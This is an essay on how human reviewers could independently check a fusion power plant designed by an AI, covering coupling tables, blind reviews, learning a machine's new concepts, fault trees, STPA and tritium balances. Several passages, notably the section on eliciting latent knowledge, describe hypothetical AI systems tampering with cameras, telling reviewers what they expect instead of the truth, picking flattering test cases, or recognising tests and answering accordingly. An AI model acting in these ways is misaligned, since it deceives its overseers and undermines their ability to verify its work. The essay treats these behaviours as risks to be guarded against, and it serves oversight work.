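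If an AI's breakdown failed this test, that would need a good explanation. Passing means much less, because even a weak relation can be enough to pass. A breakdown with 500 sensible placements and one dangerous separation would pass easily.

### Hazards in weak couplings

Clustering has a more serious problem for safety work. It groups strongly coupled parts and puts boundaries where coupling is weak, but some of the worst hazards involve couplings that are weak or absent until something breaks. In the AI-designed plant, the lithium and the water a few centimetres away normally exchange only heat through a steel wall, but they react violently if there is a leak. A table of couplings during normal operation would give little reason to group them together, and generating half a million groupings from the same table wouldn't necessarily help.

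In Simon's building, heat flows between rooms in proportion to the difference in temperature, so there are no such surprises. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that non-linearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes, is a problem for near-decomposability. In a non-linear design, reviewers who change each element slightly will learn only how the design responds to small changes.

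Reviewers can partly deal with this by making more tables. One could cover normal operation, another a loss of cooling, and others a broken pipe or a sudden collapse of the plasma. If lithium and water share a group in the table for broken pipes, somebody will examine them together. But reviewers have to think of a fault before they can simulate it, so these tables still depend on experience with other plants.

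Distance is another clue, because many accidental couplings join things that are close together. Simon observed that in most physical and biological systems, parts that interact strongly are near each other, though nerves and telephone wires are exceptions. Control cables and coolant pipes are similar exceptions in a power plant. A table of distances is easy to make from the drawings, and it would show that the lithium is next to the water even if no simulation included a leak.

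### Who supplies the list and the simulation?

All of this assumes that reviewers have a reliable list of elements. If they take the list from the AI's documentation, which omits the drain valve, their table will omit it too.

Reviewers would do better to take the list of parts from the files that builders will use to make and buy them. The AI may have left a valve out of its explanation, but if the plant will have that valve, the files have to tell somebody to order it or cut a hole for it. The AI can't shorten this list much without changing the plant itself. Reviewers could also choose their own smallest elements from these files, so that a vessel and the pipe inside it count separately.

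Such a list still has gaps. It may include a pump but leave out the controller and software that come with it. Some of the most important things in a fusion plant don't appear on any order form, including the plasma, the tritium that collects in the walls, and the hydrogen that would form after a leak. Reviewers should add these by hand.

The simulation needs similar care. If the AI supplies it and has left out an effect, the corresponding cells will contain zeros, and reviewers may conclude that two elements aren't coupled when the coupling was never calculated. Reviewers can produce a second table by building their own simulation from the geometry and the materials. Wherever the two tables differ, at least one simulation is wrong or incomplete, and reviewers know which pair of elements to look at.

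Both simulations may omit something that nobody has considered, and only tests on real hardware can reveal it. Adrian Thompson found the stray cells in his evolved circuit this way. Engineers could test prototypes of a plant's inner parts by heating or powering one element and measuring many others, including ones with no declared connection to it. These tests are slow and expensive, and engineers can't safely try every fault, so reviewers could reserve the tests for the elements near the plasma, where a standard breakdown into parts helps least.

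### Should reviewers look at the AI's breakdown first?

Reviewers who have read the AI's documents may reproduce the AI's boundaries without noticing. As a precaution, a team can record its own breakdown of the design before it sees the AI's.

At least one review tool works this way. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a system for evaluating documents in which reviewers must complete their own assessment before they can open the AI's. The tool then shows both side by side and highlights the differences. The designers intended this to stop people relying too heavily on the AI. They demonstrated the tool on the review of one research paper and did not measure whether the rule improved anyone's judgment.

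The experiments with car fault trees give some indirect support for writing down one's own ideas before looking at somebody else's. People who saw an incomplete tree failed to allow for most of what was missing. But the experiments compared one tree with another, so they don't show how well people do with no tree at all, especially when the machine is unfamiliar.

A blind pass could also waste a lot of time. Physicists needed months to understand one of Urania's detectors, and a plant is far more complicated. An honest AI's explanations might prevent many silly mistakes. It would be unreasonable to keep a whole review staff away from the documents until they understood everything.

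A small team could do the blind pass while the other reviewers read the documentation as usual. The team would only have to propose boundaries and list the couplings that worry it, which should take much less time than explaining how the plant works. After the team has submitted its breakdown, all the reviewers can compare it with the AI's. If the AI's boundaries turn out to be better, the reviewers can use them and will have a clearer idea of why they are better.

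Hiding the AI's breakdown of the design takes more than deleting the subsystem names. When comparing tools, He and colleagues found that one rival tool could get the answers from file paths, because Java developers usually keep each module's files in one folder. They removed this information to make the comparison fair. Efe and colleagues replaced every name in their netlists, gave the files meaningless paths, and checked the transcripts for signs that an agent had looked elsewhere.

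The files for a power plant would contain many similar clues in drawing numbers, folder names, colour schemes and the choice of which parts appear on the same sheet. Somebody outside the blind team would have to merge the drawings into a single model and replace the names with numbers, while keeping facts the team needs, such as what each part is made of and what flows through it. If the team gets stuck, it can open the AI's documents, but only after recording what it has found so far.

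## Can reviewers learn what the designer's new terms mean?

A blind team that groups a fusion plant's elements by their couplings might find fourteen strongly linked elements near the plasma. The team can tell from the couplings that the fourteen belong together, but not what they do. When the team opens the AI's documents, it finds the same fourteen grouped under the name "boundary conditioning", with two pages of explanation. The team's own work supports the grouping, but the name is new to everyone, and engineers can read two fluent pages and wrongly believe they understand them.

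### New words for a machine's concepts

Some researchers think people will need new words of this kind. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and AI systems have different concepts, so existing words often fit the machine's concepts badly. One example is a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The paper suggests that the program had recognised a general pattern that no human player had thought of, and that people still don't understand what it was.

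A useful new word can't be too exact or too vague. A word for the precise state of all fourteen elements at one moment would hardly ever apply twice, while reviewers would learn almost nothing from the term "plasma equipment".

A new label also makes reviewers less likely to assume they already understand the concept. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a separate name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. An odd name like "boundary conditioning" has the same advantage over a familiar one.

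Hewitt and colleagues admit that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They think a new word helps most when the concept lies just beyond what people already grasp. They also say that new words don't settle whether an explanation reflects what happens inside the machine. They judge a word by whether people can use it to get something useful, which is a weak standard for a safety review. Operators could turn up the "boundary conditioning" and get a steadier plasma every time without knowing that it also heats a lithium pipe.

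### Asking a model what its new words mean

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can explain such words. They added new words to Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word. Each training example was a question that ended with a request for an answer of the new kind, followed by such an answer. Depending on the word, the answer might be a single sentence, flattering or wrong. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, although they had never trained it on definitions.

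They tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the word. The description passed if Gemma then behaved much as it had with the word. Across seven concepts, the words themselves closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. Long descriptions, which a stronger model wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed 83%. The first one-word synonym Gemma generated closed only 25%.

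Some of the results behind these averages are odd. One new word, which made Gemma use the word "like" very often, worked fully, but its description closed only 32% of the gap. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127%, so it made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the examples. Part of that description was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. This produces wrong answers, but it probably isn't what the training examples had in common. A description can therefore pass this test without being accurate.

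Gemma also suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", a phrase that means very little to a person, its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to four.

In a plant review, a second AI might similarly read the explanation of "boundary conditioning" and act on it correctly, while engineers who read the same two pages misunderstand it. So the only way to find out whether people understand a term is to test them.

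### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

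AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers represented a concept as a direction, v, in the network's internal activity. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity along a worse one. "Simplest" means that the sizes of the numbers in v add up to as little as possible, which tends to leave most of them at zero. A direction like this picks out something that is more present in the good plan than in the bad one. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

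To check whether each concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts didn't seem new compared with human games.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after. They never named the concepts for the players.

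| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before the lesson | New puzzles solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but that mix of rises and falls implies at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than they suggest, though probably still real.

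All four players had the lesson, so there is no untaught group to compare them with. The lesson may simply have encouraged them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think players this strong look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

People learned something even without a name or a definition. In a puzzle illustrating one concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only loosely, and accept that readers may not see what its examples have in common. Reviewers of a plant should therefore ask the AI for many worked cases as well as two pages of prose, and should be able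 to ask about cases of their own. The preprint of the chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), suggests letting people query the program about alternative moves.

### Why a plant is harder than chess

Researchers can score a chess lesson quickly and objectively because all the pieces are visible, the rules are complete, and AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its move can serve as the correct answer. AlphaZero can also easily generate thousands of new positions.

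The only comparable authority on a new plant is the AI that designed it, and the reviewers are checking that AI's work. If they learned to agree with it as the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, a high score might mean that they had learned its mistakes. AlphaZero also had no chance to give a misleading explanation, because the researchers took the concepts from its internal activity and search.

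The researchers could also throw away nearly 98% of their candidate concepts for being hard to teach, but reviewers can't ignore part of a plant because it's hard to explain. And each student was among the best chess players in the world, while nobody has much experience with a new kind of plant.

Reviewers have months rather than a few sessions, can question the AI, and already know the physics of heat, force and current. These advantages make the chess results encouraging, but those results probably come from near-ideal conditions for teaching people a machine's concepts.

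### Predicting what the part will do

Reviewers could still use the format of the chess lesson. After reading about "boundary conditioning" and studying some worked cases, they would predict how the fourteen elements will behave in new cases. For example, they might predict whether the lithium gets hotter if the coolant flow falls by a fifth, or which elements move if the power fails for two seconds. They would write down their answers before anyone ran the cases in a simulation or on a test rig.

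Somebody other than the AI has to choose the cases, because the AI might choose ones where its explanation works, either deliberately or because it had those cases in mind when it wrote the explanation. Reviewers should also check the predictions against their own simulation or real hardware rather than against the AI's answers.

A second team should predict the same things from the drawings alone. If it does as well as the first team, the first team learned nothing useful from the AI's explanation, and both may have relied on what they already knew about physics.

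Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely, will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the reviewers know something. But 20 questions are too few to give good evidence that the part is safe. If the part does something unexpected in 1% of operating conditions, 20 cases chosen at random will miss it 82% of the time. Reviewers would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers can't run that many on a test rig, so they should choose most of their cases from extreme conditions and from states in which something has already broken.

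The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of cases. Some questions should be about effects that the explanation doesn't mention, such as leaks from the "structural support".

Engineers could also adapt the method that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues used on Gemma's descriptions. They would build a simple simulated part using only the AI's explanation, replace the detailed version with it, and run the simulated plant again. Wherever the two runs differ, the explanation is incomplete or wrong. This could cover far more cases than people can predict by hand, but it can't reveal an effect missing from the plant simulation.

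If reviewers pass the prediction test, they can use the term to predict how the part will behave in cases like those they tried. But passing the test doesn't show that the part does nothing else, or that the AI gave its real reason for including the part. A false explanation can lead to correct predictions, as old theories of the planets' movements did for centuries.

If reviewers fail, the explanation may be wrong, incomplete, or just too hard to follow. Asking the AI to predict the same cases can help narrow this down. If the AI is right where the reviewers are wrong, its predictions draw on something that the explanation didn't get across.

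### What the AI knows and what it reports

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about this kind of gap. It describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever is really happening. The AI may have worked out that a camera will be tampered with, because this helps it predict the footage, but people can't tell this from the footage.

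Latent knowledge is what an AI has learned because it helps with a task, whether or not the AI ever reports it. Christiano gives a simpler example in the talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model that predicts the next frame of a video may infer how fast each object is moving, although nobody asked it to.

An obvious solution is to train the AI to answer questions by rewarding correct answers. Suppose reviewers often ask, "Is there water in the lithium?" The AI could learn to report what its own model of the plant contains, or it could learn to predict what reviewers will conclude from the instruments. If the instruments are right, both methods give the same answer and earn the same reward.

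A truthful answer and the answer reviewers expect differ only when reviewers are mistaken, for example when water has seeped in beyond the reach of the moisture sensor. If the training includes such cases and reviewers grade the answers by what they believe, they reward the AI for telling them what they expect. If the training leaves these cases out, it gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* remarks that the AI might then flip a coin.

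An explanation of "boundary conditioning" could therefore satisfy every reviewer because the AI has learned what satisfies them. Asking more questions may not help much, because the AI could shape those answers to satisfy reviewers too.

In its announcement, ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's. New terms make this harder. Christiano argues that we would have made much of the progress needed to deploy powerful AI safely if we could find out what it knows even in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what it knows or how to put it into words. Whether there is water in the lithium is a straightforward case, but what "boundary conditioning" does may not be, because no ordinary description may fit it.

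ARC was looking for a solution that works even in the worst case, and its report doesn't show that existing systems behave like this. Its argument shows only that this training can't guarantee honest answers. An AI might still learn to report what it knows, perhaps because that is easier than modelling what each reviewer would think.

Reviewers can partly check this. They could simulate faults that the instruments don't show, such as water behind the sensor, and ask the AI about the plant's condition. An AI that only repeats what the instruments suggest would fail. But an AI that recognised the test could work out which answer the reviewers wanted, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure.

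### When is a translation guaranteed?

John Wentworth, who wrote the story about the garage fusion generator, has since worked on the mathematics of translating between concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a statistical model of the same world. Their models predict the same measurements, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice wants to know when Bob's latent will determine hers, whichever latent he uses.

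The theorem assumes, first, that Alice and Bob agree on how likely every combination of X₁ and X₂ is, and on how to divide what they observe into those two parts. It also assumes mediation, which means that each agent's latent, Λ, explains everything the two measurements have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means someone could work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural".

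For example, anyone can find the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from either of two well-separated portions of it. Once they know the temperature, they can learn nothing more about one portion by examining the other.

The proof starts from the fact that X₁ itself satisfies the mediation condition, so Bob could use X₁ as his latent. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's even then, it must be a function of X₁, and by the same argument, of X₂. This is the redundancy condition. In the other direction, suppose each measurement alone determines Alice's latent. Bob's latent explains everything the two measurements share, so it must determine Alice's latent too. The result also holds approximately if the conditions are nearly met.

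When a term fails these conditions, reviewers lose the guarantee, but the term may still be easy to learn. Suppose two pumps switch on and off independently, each running half the time, and the AI uses the word "mismatch" when exactly one of them is running. Knowing the state of one pump leaves the chance of a mismatch at 50%, so the word fails the redundancy condition. Reviewers could have a perfect statistical model of the two pumps with no latent that determines "mismatch", yet anyone can learn the word from one sentence.

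### Can we expect the designer's concepts to qualify?

Reviewers could read the temperature of a well-mixed coolant tank at either end, so a term for that temperature would probably meet the conditions. They are harder to meet for an unfamiliar part. Reviewers of a new kind of plant can't yet predict its measurements as well as the designer can, and they will disagree with the designer most where the documents leave out a coupling. They also have to agree with the designer on how to divide up the measurements, so the designer's choice of boundaries could affect the result.

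The redundancy condition is a particular problem for hazards. If a small crack affects only one sensor, nobody can detect it from the others, so "cracked" is not a natural latent across the full set of sensors. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some sets of measurements have no natural latent. Even when one exists, their theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it or whether it is simple enough for a person to use.

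In practice, different learners often seem to arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Another study of AlphaZero, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although the network had not been trained on human games. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, however, expect superhuman machines to widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

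Both may be right about different concepts. An AI that designs power plants will very likely have something close to our idea of temperature. But if it needed a new term like "boundary conditioning", that may be because none of our ideas fitted well.

Optimising a plant's output would not push an AI to choose natural latents, but reviewers could ask for something similar. For every new term that stands for a quantity, such as "conditioning level", the AI could name two separate sets of instruments that measure it. If their readings disagree during a test, either an instrument is faulty or the term covers more than one thing. This would catch some terms that have no stable meaning.

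The theorem can also help reviewers, because they can take Alice's place. If one of their own concepts is natural and the other conditions hold, the AI's latent determines it. So reviewers could reasonably insist that the AI report in terms of temperatures and pressures, however strange its internal model is.

### Making the designer use a fixed vocabulary

Reviewers could go further and require the AI to use a fixed vocabulary instead of inventing terms. A recent example covers engineered living materials, which contain living cells, often on an artificial scaffold. *Can We Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence the Design Language* (Díaz Lantada, Yáñez and colleagues, 2026) gives short codes for the type of cell, the structure, the scaffold, the production method and the use. For example, "BAC" means that the cells are bacteria, and "LPO" means that the surrounding material is mostly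 polymer.

The researchers applied the codes to 100 published materials and kept 20 newer ones to test an AI on examples it hadn't seen. They report that the AI assigned the codes adequately and that the codes helped with sketching new materials. A shared vocabulary like this makes designs easier to compare. If an AI must fill in every category, somebody will also notice when it leaves one out.

But Díaz Lantada and colleagues had 100 examples to check their categories against, and a new kind of plant may have none. Their scheme also has categories such as "cross-domain" and "cross-class" for materials that combine several types. In a plant review, the least familiar parts would probably fall into categories like these, even though reviewers need the most detail about those parts.

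The codes describe what a material is made of, how people make it and what they use it for, which is sensible for a design language, but they don't describe how it fails. Suppose a similar scheme covered the metal lattice that confines the plasma, carries the coolant and breeds the fuel. It could list all three functions correctly, and reviewers still wouldn't know whether a coolant leak would weaken the magnetic field. If the scheme allowed only one function per part, the AI would have to give the new part a familiar and misleading name.

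It would be better to fix the vocabulary at a lower level. The AI could invent the term "boundary conditioning", but would have to define it using materials, positions, temperatures, forces, currents, flows and signals. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but object that long descriptions are clumsy. It would be clumsy, for example, to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". But reviewers can use the short name in meetings and check the long definition when it matters.

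### A proof still depends on its definitions

Mathematicians already work like this when they use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks proofs. Every new term needs a definition in earlier terms, all the way down to a few basic rules. After a person or an AI writes a proof, a small program checks each step. Readers who trust the checker can skip the steps, even if there are thousands. But they still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because the checker can't verify that these express the intended meaning.

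For example, a programmer might define a correct sorting program as one whose output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this definition, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

An AI might similarly prove that its control software always keeps the plant in a "safe state". If the definition of that state limits temperature and magnetic force but doesn't rule out water touching lithium, the plant can still catch fire even if the proof is correct. The proof is also about a mathematical model of the plant, and only experiments can show whether the steel and lithium behave as modeled.

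Even so, a proof could save reviewers a lot of work. They might have to judge fifty definitions instead of following the software through every possible sequence of events. They can test each definition by looking for a state that satisfies it but that any engineer would call dangerous. Other AI systems could help by arguing over whether a definition is right. An engineer who knew about lithium could find the gap in the definition of "safe state" without help, by asking what might start a fire and checking whether the definition rules it out.

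## How far can reviewers get by starting from hazards and whole-plant behaviour?

An engineer can ask what might start a fire in a plant without knowing what the AI calls any of its parts. Reviewers could plan much of their work this way, by writing down what must never happen, working out what could cause it, and measuring what the plant as a whole takes in, stores and gives off. They would eventually need the AI's account of the design, but they would already have their own questions by then.

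### Working down from an accident

Engineers call the unwanted event at the start of a fault tree the top event. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) explain how to build the tree down from it. Analysts ask what could directly cause the top event, then what could cause each of those causes, and so on. An OR gate joins causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if all of them are needed.

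Another common method, failure mode and effect analysis, works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. Reviewers start with a list of components and work out what happens if each one fails, so they need the designer's list from the start, whereas with a fault tree they don't need it until later.

Suppose the top event for the AI-designed fusion plant is that a large amount of tritium escapes from the site. Part of the tree might look like this:

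- Tritium escapes if it leaves its equipment AND the building fails to hold it.
- Tritium leaves its equipment if a wall breaks, OR it seeps through hot metal, OR a fire drives it out.
- A fire could start if lithium meets water.
- Lithium meets water if the steel between them leaks, OR if some pipe or valve connects them.

Reviewers can get this far with physics and a list of the materials in the plant. To go further, they need to know which pipes and valves exist. If the AI has left the drain valve off its list, the branch for connecting valves will be empty. Inspectors who see the empty branch will still know to check the pipework for such valves, which the AI's parts list alone gave them no reason to do.

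Fault trees use a diamond to mark an event that analysts haven't broken down, either because it matters little or because they lack information. Reviewers of a novel plant should keep the two kinds of diamond separate, because those that mark missing information show where the review still depends on the designer.

Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree includes only the faults its analysts find most credible, so the calculated risk can be far too low.

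*Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Bedford and Cooke, 2001) describes the method's mixed record in nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full-scale analysis of this kind. An expert panel found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island was badly damaged in a sequence of events that the study had predicted but assigned an unrealistic probability. The study's analysts also knew that type of reactor well, whereas nobody knows the AI's plant well.

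### Asking what controls each danger

Some accidents happen even though no part has broken. For example, a valve may open exactly as the software commands, but the software's model of what is happening in the plant is wrong. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to find accidents like this. The *STPA Handbook* divides the method into four steps.

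Analysts begin with losses, such as deaths or contaminated land, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard must describe a state of the whole system without naming a component, because naming one makes other causes easy to overlook. The handbook recommends a short list, usually no more than seven to ten hazards. For the fusion plant, two could be "the plant releases radioactive material" and "materials that react violently come into contact". For the 737 MAX, "the aircraft dives without a command from its pilots" would have covered MCAS, whatever it was called.

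Next, analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what can act on the plant, the commands they can give, and the feedback they receive. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop too soon. Finally, they look for what might cause this, such as a faulty sensor.

Reviewers could apply this to the lithium and water before they open the AI's documents. If water reaches the lithium, something has to detect it and shut off the flow. Reviewers can then ask the AI to point out the sensor, the controller and the valve. If there is no sensor, they have found a serious gap without using any of the AI's labels. If there is a sensor, they can ask whether water could collect where it wouldn't be detected.

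Reviewers need the designer's account when they draw the control structure of a finished design. But a routine with a harmless-sounding name might also be able to open a water valve. Reviewers should therefore start at the valve and trace back every signal that can move it, rather than start from the AI's list of controllers.

A control structure also doesn't usually show which parts are close together or how a fire would spread. The lithium and the water could be a few centimetres apart with no line between them on the diagram, so reviewers would still need the drawings.

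| Step | What reviewers can do alone | What they need from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree: top event | Name the accident | Nothing |
| Fault tree: upper branches | Work out direct causes from physics | Which materials the plant contains |
| Fault tree: lower branches | Mark the branches that are still empty | Every wall, pipe and valve |
| STPA: losses and hazards | Write the list | Almost nothing |
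| STPA: control structure | List what the plant must detect and control | Every controller, command and sensor |
| STPA: unsafe commands and their causes | Ask the standard questions | What the software does with its signals |

Leveson (2003) reported that in one example STPA gave a more complete analysis than a fault tree. Leveson invented STPA, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Reviewers can use both methods, since a fault tree can include a leak between neighbouring parts and STPA can find software that acts on a false reading.

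Replacing the AI's list of parts with a list of functions would be of limited help. Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction* that dividing a machine by function doesn't help analysts find a function that is missing or unsafe as designed.

### Where did the tritium go?

Reviewers can also check quantities that must balance, whatever the AI calls its components. A deuterium-tritium plant burns about 56 kg of tritium for every gigawatt-year of fusion energy, or roughly 150 g a day at one gigawatt of fusion power.

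No operator could buy that much tritium. A typical heavy-water fission reactor, the main civilian source, makes about 130 g a year. The plant must therefore breed its own. *Assessment of Challenges for Tritium Accountancy and Control in Fusion Energy Systems* (Sindelar, Babineau and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement at 10% to 20% more than the plant burns. If the AI calls its lithium layer a "radiation shield" and doesn't describe any part as a breeder, reviewers know at once that something is missing from the documents.

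Once the plant is running, its operators can draw up a balance, much as a shop compares its sales with its stock. Klein, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Tritium Accountancy in Fusion Systems*, give an equation that amounts to this:

missing = (start + received + bred) − (burned + known losses + shipped out + end)

"Start" and "end" are the amounts measured on site at the beginning and end of the period. Suppose a one-gigawatt plant starts the year with 1 kg and receives none from outside. It breeds 61.6 kg, burns 56 kg, loses 0.1 kg in known ways, ships out 4.5 kg and ends with 1.5 kg. Half a kilogram is missing. It may have soaked into the walls, leaked out or been stolen, or the measurements may be wrong.

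Measurement error is a serious problem. Sindelar and colleagues report that people can measure tritium in a still tank to within a few percent or better, but that nobody has an established way to measure how much tritium a fusion plant burns or breeds. Even if reviewers could estimate each day's burn to within 2%, random errors would only partly cancel over time, and an error that was always in the same direction would keep adding up.

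| Time at full power | Tritium burned | Uncertainty if the errors are random | Uncertainty if they all go the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.15 kg | 3 g | 3 g |
| 30 days | 4.6 kg | 17 g | 92 g |
| 1 year | 56 kg | 59 g | 1,120 g |

In the worst case, the uncertainty after a year is larger than the 1 kg the plant started with, so the missing half kilogram could easily be an error. More frequent balances would help, but operators need the tritium to be still while they measure it, and a fusion plant keeps it moving to reduce the amount on site.

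Klein and colleagues conclude that operators will have to draw wide boundaries for these balances. There may be one area for deliveries, one for the whole fusion process, and perhaps one for waste. This helps reviewers in one way, because the boundaries depend on the limits of measurement rather than on the AI's names. But reviewers can't tell from the balance which part of the process is holding the missing tritium.

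A new plant will also lose some tritium even when nothing is wrong. Staff at the Savannah River Site, which handles tritium for the US weapons programme, have found that significant amounts pass into and through the materials meant to contain it. Reviewers should expect some to go missing in the first months, which will make any other loss easy to explain away.

A balance is too slow and too coarse to detect leaks to the outside. Monitors on the air and water leaving Savannah River can detect a release as it happens, and reviewers can install similar ones at a fusion plant without knowing anything about the machinery inside.

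### Why the measurements must be independent

Operators can measure how much tritium goes into the fusion chamber and how much comes back out. The difference has either burned or stayed in the chamber, and they can only work out how much of each by estimating the burn. If that estimate comes from the AI's own model, unburned tritium can be recorded as burned. This could happen without the AI lying, if its model slightly overestimates the burn.

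Reviewers could install their own neutron detectors, because each fusion reaction of this kind releases one neutron. Klein and colleagues caution that a few detectors would cover only part of the reaction, and that the model used to interpret their readings could add bias. They suggest cutting up a used chamber to measure how much tritium it holds, which is costly but improves later estimates.

Reviewers can also estimate the burn from the plant's heat. Each reaction releases a fixed amount of energy, so a plant that produced one gigawatt-year of fusion energy must have burned about 56 kg of tritium. If the AI's records say 58 kg, reviewers need an explanation for the 2 kg difference. They would need to correct for the extra heat that neutrons produce in the blanket. They should also read the instruments directly, because the plant's control software might apply the same mistaken model to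 every reading.

### Counting stored energy

Reviewers can also check where the plant's stored energy would go in a failure. Suppose its magnet coils store 50 gigajoules, roughly as much as ITER's and equivalent to about 12 tonnes of TNT. If the coils suddenly stop superconducting, that energy turns into heat. If the AI's documents show 40 gigajoules going safely into resistors outside the machine, reviewers can ask what the other 10 will heat, even if they don't know which subsystem the coils belong to.

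Heat balances have the same weakness as tritium balances. In a one-gigawatt plant, a 1% error is 10 megawatts, so a hairline water leak would never show up.

The lithium shows why reviewers must choose the totals carefully. Each tonne that reacts fully with water gives off roughly 30 gigajoules, so two tonnes could release more energy than the magnets. A balance that covered only magnetic and thermal energy would miss this. But the list of ways to store a lot of energy is fairly short. Besides magnetic, thermal and chemical energy, it includes pressure, moving machinery and radioactive decay. The list comes from physics and is the same for every plant, so reviewers can go through it without the designer's help.

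Reviewers can also use totals to set an upper limit on the worst case. If releasing all the tritium on site at once would not endanger people outside the fence, reviewers don't need to find every escape route to protect them. A test machine with a few grams of tritium might pass this check, but a power plant with a kilogram or so might not. The check doesn't cover the danger to workers inside.

### What happened when Oklo's account fell short

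In March 2020 the company Oklo applied to build Aurora, a small fission reactor of an unusual type, in Idaho. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022. According to the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the staff had noticed gaps at the start and created a two-step review for it. Oklo had to settle four basic matters before the staff would plan the full review, and the staff expected this to take five months.

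Two of the four were still open at the end. One was the worst accident the reactor could credibly have, and the other was which equipment its safety depended on. Oklo claimed that the reactor needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. This may have been true, but the NRC said Oklo hadn't explained in enough detail how it reached that conclusion.

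The NRC staff held public meetings, inspected Oklo's internal documents and sent written questions. Oklo responded in 2021 with two general reports on its methods. The NRC judged that the reports contained concepts rather than methods that others could repeat, and that the revised versions added nothing substantive.

These questions were about hazards and didn't depend on how Oklo had named its parts, but the NRC couldn't answer them by itself. Reviewers of an AI-designed plant would be in a similar position, and could usefully copy the demand for a repeatable method. If the AI says it has found the worst accident, reviewers should be able to apply the same method and arrive at the same accident.

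Oklo had earlier tried a "technology-inclusive" method, which gives developers of many reactor types one procedure for classifying equipment and choosing which accidents to analyse. It then used its own approach. The NRC later endorsed a version of the shared method but didn't require it. A shared procedure would help reviewers of an unfamiliar plant because they would already know the steps.

The NRC made no finding about the reactor's safety when it refused Oklo's application, and it left Oklo free to apply again. The letter gives only the NRC's side, and the technical review had been on hold at Oklo's request for about half of the time since it began. Still, the case shows that a regulator can refuse an application because it doesn't know enough, without having to prove that the design is dangerous.

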